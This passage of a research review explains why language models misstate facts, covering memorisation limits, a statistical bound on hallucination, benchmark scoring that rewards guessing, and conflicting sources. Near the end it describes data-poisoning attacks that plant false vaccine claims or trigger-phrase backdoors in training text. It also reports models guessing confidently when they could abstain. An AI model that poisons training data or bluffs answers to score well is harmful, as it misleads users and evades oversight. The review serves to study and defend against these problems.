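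It also grew with the number of passes over the facts, but with diminishing returns:

C = C* − α · exp(−β · E)

Here C is the capacity after E passes, C* is the limit it approaches, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing to the 95% standard. Pretraining makes few passes over its data, so a model sees a fact that appears in only a handful of documents far fewer than 35 times.

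Lu and colleagues extrapolate from similar experiments on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, and estimate that memorising all of it would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, which could hold 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter. This is several times what the birth date in the table needs, so the models in this study used their parameters much less efficiently than Allen-Zhu and Li's. The estimate extends a line fitted to small models by a factor of thousands, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

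The team then trained models on two kinds of facts at once and varied how often each appeared. Making one kind more frequent improved the model's memory for it and worsened its memory for the other. So a model learns rare facts less well both because they seldom appear in its training text and because frequent facts take up the model's capacity.

The order of the training data also affects which facts a model retains. A model trained only on which author wrote which book reproduced 76.1% of those facts. After further training on company longitudes, it reproduced none of them. Pretraining shuffles its documents, so it never switches subject this abruptly, but later training could still erase a fact that appears only near the beginning.

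Models also store related facts inefficiently. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to recall a company's legal representative and also to recall the company from the representative, the second direction took about as much capacity as a set of unrelated facts. A person who learns one direction usually knows the other without learning it separately. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) links such asymmetries to how often each name appears in the pretraining text.

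### What larger models gain

Larger models remember more rare facts, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. According to the paper, a small model's parameters do change when it trains on something rare, but updates from frequent material undo the change before the rare material appears again. A larger model keeps part of the change and can build on it. To test this, the researchers inserted examples of a comparison task into pretraining at a constant overall rate, either spread out or in widely separated clumps. Long gaps between clumps made learning worse. The explanation fits what Lu and colleagues saw with facts, but the experiment tested a skill, so it doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

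Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others had fewer than 50. An automatic system then checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier and gave it a score between 0 and 1. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

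score = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two variables accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family of models, and ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08 across families. The number of publications is only a stand-in for how much the models had read about each topic. The models also chose which works to list, so the scores probably favour the famous ones.

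It is less clear whether better training methods can replace size. Newer small models often match older large ones on tests of reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that this does not extend to rare facts, because a founding year that cannot be inferred from other facts has to be stored in the model. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, those of the same size improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had kept pace with reasoning, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

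The method makes the link with size look somewhat more consistent than it is. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which removed some of the cases that would have gone against the trend. The study is also a preprint by a single author at a company. The lack of improvement over time is more interesting, because there is no obvious reason the filter would produce it.

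Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters (a quintillion, in one place in their paper) to answer rare questions as well as people do. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models. They estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts in the study's benchmark, though both models very probably have far fewer than a quadrillion parameters. In many of the remaining errors, the model had encoded the fact but failed to recall it when asked directly. Letting a model reason at length before answering recovered many of these facts.

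The two 2026 results probably concern facts of different rarity, so they need not conflict. Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. As models grow, the facts they miss become more obscure, and recall becomes the main problem for the facts they have learned.

### Gaps that size does not close

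However many parameters a model has, it cannot learn from a crawl about changes that happened afterwards. DCLM-Pool, the large open collection built from Common Crawl, ends in 2022, so a model trained only on it cannot learn from it that Keir Starmer became the British prime minister in July 2024. Changes shortly before the cut-off are also harder to learn because fewer pages reflect them. Rishi Sunak took office in October 2022, so pages that call him prime minister cover about two months of the collection, compared with more than three years for David Cameron. A larger model may be better at using a date in the question to pick the right name, but if the question gives no date, the text favours people who held the office for longer. Retrieval is the usual remedy, and Kandpal and colleagues found that adding three paragraphs from Wikipedia to the input also helped a great deal with rare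 facts.

Other facts are missing because they are too obvious to write down. People tend to mention a sheep's colour when it is black, for example. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, give the example of a corpus that includes the fact that chimpanzees and baboons eat fruit, but not that gorillas do. A model can fill these gaps by analogy. Lu and colleagues saw this with companies that were not in the training data. A model could sometimes estimate a company's longitude from a place in its name, or guess that a fruit shop had less capital than an investment firm.

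Analogy also leads models to infer false facts. Kassner and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on invented facts in which half of the relations were symmetric, like "is married to", and the other half were random. BERT learned that symmetric relations work in both directions, but it treated nearly all the random ones the same way. In another experiment, a scaled-down BERT that could not memorise everything learned facts that fitted their group's pattern more easily than exceptions. These are small experiments with an old model, and current models draw inferences far better. Larger models therefore probably miss fewer unwritten facts that follow a pattern, but they will still get an unwritten exception wrong if they guess it by analogy.

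Facts recorded mainly in other languages are a mixed case. Liu and colleagues found that frequency predicted recall in every language they tested, and that OLMo was much less accurate in most of them than in English. Some knowledge did cross over. In Catalan, the model correctly recalled 384 of the 1,197 facts even though their counts were below the best cut-off for that language, and the researchers attribute most such cases to documents in English. The transfer was limited, mainly to relations that involve names, and languages in the Latin alphabet seemed to benefit most. (Their counts could not tell a French page that mentions France and Paris from an English one, which makes those languages harder to judge.)

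All of these facts also appear in English, so the study provides little evidence about whether knowledge transfers from other languages into English. Many corpora are built with an English filter that discards pages in other languages before training starts. If the history of a village exists only in Catalan, the filter removes it, and a model of any size trained on the remaining text cannot learn it.

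## Why error-free training text would still leave false answers

Models also give answers when the fact is missing from their training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Probably no one had published all three dates as his birthday, so removing false pages from the training text would probably not have helped.

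Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining can produce errors like this even when the text contains no false sentences. The 2025 paper extended the proof to questions and replies such as "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

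### Facts that follow no rule

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala's examples include a person's birthday and the fact that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Other facts are systematic. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that statement, because it can learn the rule from other examples. Nothing in the theory implies that a model should get systematic facts like this wrong.

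To make the model's task easy, Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is drawn independently from the same source. They also assume that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

### Estimating what the text leaves out

The singleton rate for a kind of fact is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples of that kind. If a corpus contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are each the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%.

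This rate also estimates how much the corpus is missing. If we remove one of the million statements at random, the remaining text lacks that person's birthday only if the statement was a singleton, which has a 20% probability. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so it too has about a 20% chance of concerning someone the corpus does not cover. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

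If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone missing from the corpus. A model that always answers with a date will be right on about one in 365 of these. Even if it remembers every birthday it has seen, it will get 19.9% of all birthday questions wrong.

These unavoidable errors concern people missing from the text. A model with a perfect memory would answer correctly about all 200,000 singletons, and the proof uses their number only to estimate how many other people are missing. Real models often fail to learn a fact from one mention, so they should make more errors than a model with a perfect memory.

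### Why a base model guesses

A model could avoid giving false answers about people missing from its training text by saying "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this. If web pages nearly always continue "was born on" with a date, a model that often declined to give one would have a higher loss. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the corpus does not solve the problem, because the model learns to decline about as often as the writers did, and the writers were not declining in the cases where the model lacks the fact.

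In their proof, Kalai and Vempala express this through calibration, which they apply to whole facts because the same fact can be worded in many ways. They group together the statements that a model produces with roughly equal probability, and call the model calibrated if every group's total probability equals its total share of real text.

The 2025 proof needs only a weaker condition. It divides statements into those the model gives a probability above a certain cut-off and those below it, then compares the model's total probability for the upper group with that group's share of real text. The difference, δ, is the model's miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it reduces the loss. If the upper group's total were too low, multiplying each probability in that group by the same factor slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss.

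### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues connect false answers to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this test are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are false, drawn evenly from all plausible false statements. Any language model can take the test without further training. Count a statement as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and as judged invalid otherwise. Then

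err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model produces a false statement, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements.

The proof covers the two ways to misjudge a statement. One is to place a false statement above the cut-off. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the false statements share half of the test evenly. But the model produces a false statement above the cut-off with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that statement's share of the test.

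A model can also misclassify true statements by giving them probabilities below the cut-off. If these statements make up a share s of real text, they account for s/2 of the test. The total probability the model gives to everything below the cut-off must be within δ of s. True statements there can receive at most |V|/|E| of that total, since none has a probability above 1/|E|, and the rest goes to false statements.

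The bound can be very close to the actual error, as it is for one person whose birthday is missing from the training text. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365. Because there are 364 wrong dates, the cut-off is 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at 0, the formula gives an error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error is 364/365, also 99.7%.

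A calibrated model that rarely produced falsehoods would also have to be good at telling true statements from false ones, which no model can do for arbitrary facts it has never seen.

### The bound and its correction terms

For arbitrary facts, the reduction leads to a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is again miscalibration. The term 2/|E| accounts for lucky guesses and for "I don't know", which counts as valid. The term with N accounts for chance variation in which facts the sample includes.

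Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That leaves out the correction terms, and the sampling term can be large. With 364 wrong answers and perfect calibration, the formula gives:

| Birthday statements in training | Sampling term | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
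| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

"About 20%" is therefore a fair summary only for very large samples. Under the same theorem, some calibrated model would do no worse than about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the bound is uninformative. It is also uninformative for the capitals of countries, because their singleton rate is zero. References to books and articles are a harder case for the theory as a general explanation of hallucination. Most publications appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself causes these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Errors of that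 kind would also remain if the training text were error-free.

### Invented dates and popular myths

The wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday have a different cause and remedy from imitative falsehoods, which repeat what many people have written. One such falsehood is that one dog year equals seven human years. A developer can reduce that error by removing pages that make the claim, or by rewarding a better answer in post-training. There is no false page to remove for the birthday, so the developer has to supply the date, through more training text or retrieval, or get the model to answer "I don't know."

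### Ways around the bound

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate but would be very badly calibrated as a model of web text. Post-training can move a language model toward this behavior because the model no longer has to match how often people write things.

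Giving up calibration would not prevent false answers, though. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that, under the theory's assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated. A badly calibrated model can also be confidently wrong, like the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues found gave many wrong answers with near certainty.

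Without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements, one of the correction terms in Kalai and Vempala's original bound grows with the size of the corpus, until the bound can no longer rule out that a large enough corpus would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds, which are based on innovation, don't have this problem, so more data alone cannot remove the error as long as the model keeps producing statements it has not seen.

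Das and Srivastava point out that the framework defines truth oddly. Under this definition, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia would count as false.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also too strong for many subjects. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe that it would make scientific discovery practically impossible for any model, since a discovery is a true statement that the training text lacks. Chemistry, for example, makes some untested formulas far more plausible than others. The assumption suits birthdays much better, because other people's birthdays are almost no help in predicting a stranger's.

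Letting the model look things up is the most practical remedy, since retrieval can supply facts that the training text lacks or that the model has not retained. But some people's birthdays are not published anywhere. When a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or answer "I don't know".

### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose another test also takes away three points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p under the usual rule and p − 3(1 − p) under the stricter one.

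| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, usual rule | Expected score, wrong answers cost 3 | Score for "I don't know", either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Under the usual rule even a blind guess at a birthday beats admitting ignorance. Under the stricter rule an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes t the break-even point. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

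Developers use test scores to help choose data, training methods and finished models, so tests that reward guessing can lead to models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

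They tried this on four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. To reduce hallucination, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Judged by accuracy alone, the more reliable version of all four models looks worse. The team then added a scoring rule to each question that gave partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. With half credit, equivalent to a penalty of one point, the same method raised every model's score. With credits of 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four models without the method scored below zero on the penalty scale. Abstaining scores zero on that scale,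 so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting this method. It does not measure how much such decisions contribute to hallucination in current models. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how serious an error would be, so a model that abstains well under stated rules may still misjudge when to answer ordinary questions.

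Other research suggests that models already have some of the information they would need to recognise unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten post-trained models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before each reply, they compared the model's leaning towards answering with its leaning towards abstaining. The difference separated the two kinds of question well above chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Some components in the later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to change the outcome. This fits the idea that models guess when they could abstain, though the study didn't test whether grading had caused this.

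### Testing the theory on controlled text

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound on models whose training facts they controlled. They started with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

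Next they trained small, older language models further on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples. In one run with T5-Small, where the singleton rate was 27.65%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. False statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy at completing specific facts stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept improving slowly.

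In GPT-2, repetition late in training increased false statements, and repetition early in training reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2's design is closer than T5's to that of current chat models, so the 40% figure is probably optimistic for them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may mention too often whatever its developers repeat. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication, so a test by people less connected to the theory would be useful.

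### What the bound implies for choosing training text

Removing false pages cannot bring the error below the bound, because the bound already assumes that the training text has no false pages. Filtering can even increase the error if it removes the only page that mentions a true fact. If a filter kept one page in ten at random, a fact mentioned on 20 pages would have an 88% chance of surviving, while a fact mentioned on one page would have a 10% chance. Real filters do not choose at random, but they can still remove rare facts.

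Adding true documents that contain missing facts directly reduces false answers. In the example, if a register of births contained the answers to half of the birthday questions that the corpus could not answer, and the model learned the new dates, the unavoidable error would fall from about 20% to about 10%.

Repeating documents already in the corpus lowers the number of singletons without adding any missing birthdays. Because copies are not independent draws, the number of singletons no longer estimates how much is missing. Removing duplicates can likewise raise the number without losing any facts. Repetition can still help a model retain facts it would otherwise lose, and the experiments with T5 suggest that it can also make a model more likely to state familiar facts when it writes freely.

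Training on a corpus with fewer facts that appear only once may make models worse at proposing new scientific results. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both model families they tested, models made more correct new proposals when that share was higher, and differences in the diversity of the training data did not explain the gain.

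## What models learn when their sources contradict each other

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that every training document is true. On the web, some pages say that one dog year equals seven human years, and others say that a dog's first year is closer to fifteen. If nothing else on the pages distinguishes the two versions, training favours the true one only if it is more common, as with Canberra and Sydney.

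Web pages that contradict each other usually differ in other ways too. The wrong pages may all make the same mistake or each make a different one. They may look less reliable than the right ones, and they may come earlier or later in training. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of these differences with small models and artificial facts, because that lets them vary one difference at a time.

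### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether it matters whether errors agree with one another. The main experiment trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would therefore split its probability evenly between the two.

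In one corpus, the errors were scattered. For example, the correct answer to "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might contain a slip in the last step and give 2x + 11. In the other corpus, one false rule produced all the errors in problems of a given type. For example, a rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, giving the answer 2x + 5. A coherent error is one that a corpus repeats consistently in this way.

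When the errors were scattered, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions. When the errors followed one false rule, it assigned them 48.8%, and three smaller models assigned them between 43.5% and 46.4%. So training slightly favoured correct solutions over scattered errors, but it did not filter out the false rule.

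The figures for the false rule are below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among problems whose two solutions were the same length, the correct ones got 46.7% to 49.3%.

The difference may arise because a model can predict every correct solution once it has learned algebra, but has to memorise each scattered error separately. A false rule, however, may be as easy to learn as a true one. Krestnikov started from a version of this idea, that models favour answers they can compress into a short description, but no longer claims that the experiments demonstrate it.

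### Why comparing pairs of answers exaggerates the preference

The usual test gives a model pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and counts how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. The model with 86 million parameters did so in 87.4% of pairs, which looks like a strong bias toward truth.

Suppose a problem has ten possible errors and the model cannot predict which one the corpus contains. If it gives 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each error, the errors also total 50%, so the model does not favor the truth overall. But the correct answer is ten times as probable as any single error, so it scores higher whenever it is compared with one of them.

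To avoid this, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(errorᵢ))

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. The table gives the results in per cent. In the second and last columns, 50 means no preference.

| Parameters | Share against all possible scattered errors | Share against the one error in the corpus | Pairs won by the correct solution | Share against one false rule |
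|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions score 59% when all possible errors count and 87% in the usual pairwise test. Measured as the margin above 50%, the pairwise test therefore overstates the preference for correct solutions about fourfold.

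Small models give a lot of probability to solutions they have never seen, so the 18.6% at the smallest size does not mean that they prefer errors. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answers only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million. The full count could therefore miss a small model's weak preference for correct solutions. On a second corpus, which mixed correct and wrong solutions without pairing them, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

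Scattered errors can do less damage to a model's answers than coherent ones, even when the model has no preference for the truth, because they split the probability among many wrong answers. If a correct answer has a probability of 50% and ten errors have 5% each, software that always picks the most probable answer will pick the correct one. Krestnikov tested the 86-million-parameter models on 500 problems, always taking the most probable next token. Those trained with scattered errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%.

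### Which errors training filters out

Krestnikov claimed in the first version of the paper that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Two experiments seemed to support this, but neither did under the full count. In one, each problem's error came from one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47.0% to 79.1% because it split the errors between the rules, but the correct solutions' share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

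In the other experiment, a single false rule added a number from a table to the first product in the problem. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and more entries made the rule more complex. At 86 million parameters, the share for correct solutions was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, so making the false rule more complex did not strengthen the preference for truth. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that it did, as well as the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for truth exists at every model size.

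The 55.6% figure is an exception to the main result. A table with one entry is a single consistent false rule, so the share should have been about 50%, but it was higher at every size. This rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why the rule did worse than expected, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule allow training to filter it out.

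The result did change when a model could predict which error was coming. In a further experiment, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. A model with 474 million parameters then gave the correct solutions a share of 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters behaved similarly. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error in the corpus. The share might also have fallen because the model had become less sure of its arithmetic, which the saved results cannot rule out.

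Krestnikov's single-author preprint is about artificial maths problems, and he makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger. He did run one test on natural text, mixing original Wikipedia paragraphs with copies altered by a fixed set of swaps, such as replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out this coherent error either. Random swaps, unlike fixed ones, can produce a huge number of different wrong versions of the same paragraph.

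If the pattern holds for the web in general, misprinted dates and careless sums should do little harm, because different sources rarely make the same mistake. Myths are more of a problem because people tend to repeat the same error, as with the rule about dog years, where almost everyone gives the same number.

### How often each version appears

When errors follow a consistent rule, the version a model prefers depends largely on how often each version appears in the training data. Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Each problem had only one false version, so the scores cannot have been distorted by errors being split among several versions.

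Correct answers hold up much better against scattered errors. Krestnikov also trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora with one, two or four different errors for each correct solution. A model that only matched frequencies would have assigned the correct solutions probabilities of 50%, 33% and 20%, but the trained models assigned them 56%, 45% and 36%. Even when errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the correct solution was usually more probable than any particular error, because about eight possible errors shared the remaining 64%.

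Counting true and false pages can therefore be misleading. A model may learn the right date of a battle if thirty pages give it and seventy give assorted wrong dates, but probably not if all seventy copied the same wrong date.

### Text that looks reliable

Contradictory claims often come in different kinds of writing, and a model can use the difference in style to favor one claim over another. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 in a novel-style one. Each version appeared in five wordings, so both were equally frequent. They then trained LLaMA2-7B, an existing 7-billion-parameter model, on both versions and checked which one it gave a higher probability when each was stated in short, plain sentences.

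| Comparison | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |

Each side of a comparison had only one version of each fact, so these scores avoid the problem that inflates scores on Krestnikov's pairwise test. The model still favored the newspaper version when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it was not simply matching their style. In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Two Chinese models had a similar preference.

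Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text predict that it agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of these people, additional texts supported the first group's version nine times as often as the second's. The model then also favoured the first group's version for people who had no additional texts. The preference for newspaper style likewise disappeared when additional texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they mostly supported the novels.

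This fits the hypothesis that models group truthful writers together into a persona. But the experiment rewarded agreement with other texts, and agreement is a good guide to truth only where most texts are right. A formal style is also easy to copy, so a model could be somewhat more likely to adopt a dishonest site's claims if they are written like a newspaper's.

The position of the cue also seems to matter. When the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography instead of the beginning, the model's internal activity no longer separated the two groups. This is probably because the model processes text from left to right, so it has already predicted the birth date by the time it reaches the name. For the same reason, a note at the bottom of a page saying that the article is satire may not help.

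These preferences are modest and come from further training on invented biographies. The team did not test whether pretraining on real web pages produces them in the same way.

### False text late in training

Developers sometimes update a finished model by training it on newer text, which is called continual pretraining. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied what happens when the new text contradicts facts the model has already learned. They paired simple facts with plausible false alternatives. For example, the rubber object that hockey players hit is a puck, and the false version called it a ball. They presented both versions as encyclopedia entries, news items, forum posts and other kinds of text.

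For the training experiments they used 52 of these items and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They varied how much of the new text was false:

| Share of new text that was false | How often the models preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

(The abstract gives "over 55%" for everything from 50% upwards, but the detailed results support that figure only from 90%.)

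Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Of the rest, about a tenth gave the false version when 10% of the new text was false, somewhat under half when 50% was, and around three-quarters or more when 90% was. The answers thus roughly followed the frequencies in the new text, despite what the models had already read about hockey.

Real updates would probably have much weaker effects. The new text in this study consisted only of these items, whereas a fresh web crawl mentions pucks rarely, usually correctly, and among much other material. The study shows that false text can override a fact late in training, but it did not test whether the same text would have done less harm earlier. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, training on company longitudes erased what a model knew about book authors, which suggests that the order matters at least when the subject changes abruptly.

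Churina and colleagues saw the models' answers change little for long periods, then switch suddenly to the false version. When all the new text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The batch size in the paper's appendix puts that at a million tokens at most, although the main text gives 100,000.

Such changes would be easy to miss with standard tests. Scores on TruthfulQA stayed much the same in most conditions, though scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell sharply. The models also gave fewer correct answers when the team asked the questions in Russian, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false one from the English text.

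### Planting false claims in training data

Someone can try to make a model repeat a false claim by making the claim more common in its training text. This is a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately altering training data to change a model's behaviour. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little text this might take in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. In The Pile, a widely used training collection, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with false articles about vaccines. Harmful content increased by 4.8%, and the 2,000 articles cost five dollars to generate, according to their result as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

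The percentage makes the attack look smaller than it was, because most of a training collection has nothing to do with vaccines. If 0.01% of the collection were about vaccines, for instance, that would be 10 million tokens, and a million false ones would make up about a tenth of the training text on the subject. An attacker needs far less text to change a corpus's coverage of one narrow topic than to change the corpus as a whole.

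As in *Layer of Truth*, ordinary tests did not reveal the damage. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. It also describes a remedy from Alber and colleagues that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. The remedy caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This is more like fact-checking than filtering, because it checks finished answers and leaves the training text unchanged.

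The team put the articles directly into the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get them past a crawler, duplicate removal and quality filters. The result also doesn't mean that a few pages can replace a well-known fact. News reports on poisoning often cite a finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model, whatever its size. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, for example, presents 250 as the number needed to get information into a model. The main experiments behind that number taught models to produce gibberish after a special trigger phrase. Ordinary web text hardly ever contains such a phrase, so nothing contradicts the planted documents, whereas a false claim about vaccines has to compete with all the accurate pages about them.

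### State media and sites written for chatbots

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer through its training text or through a page it retrieves while answering. People often mistake evidence of retrieval for evidence about training, particularly in discussions of Russian propaganda.

The best evidence of an effect on training concerns ordinary state-controlled media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, conclude from six studies that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. The studies first examine state-coordinated media in open training collections, then move to pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models.

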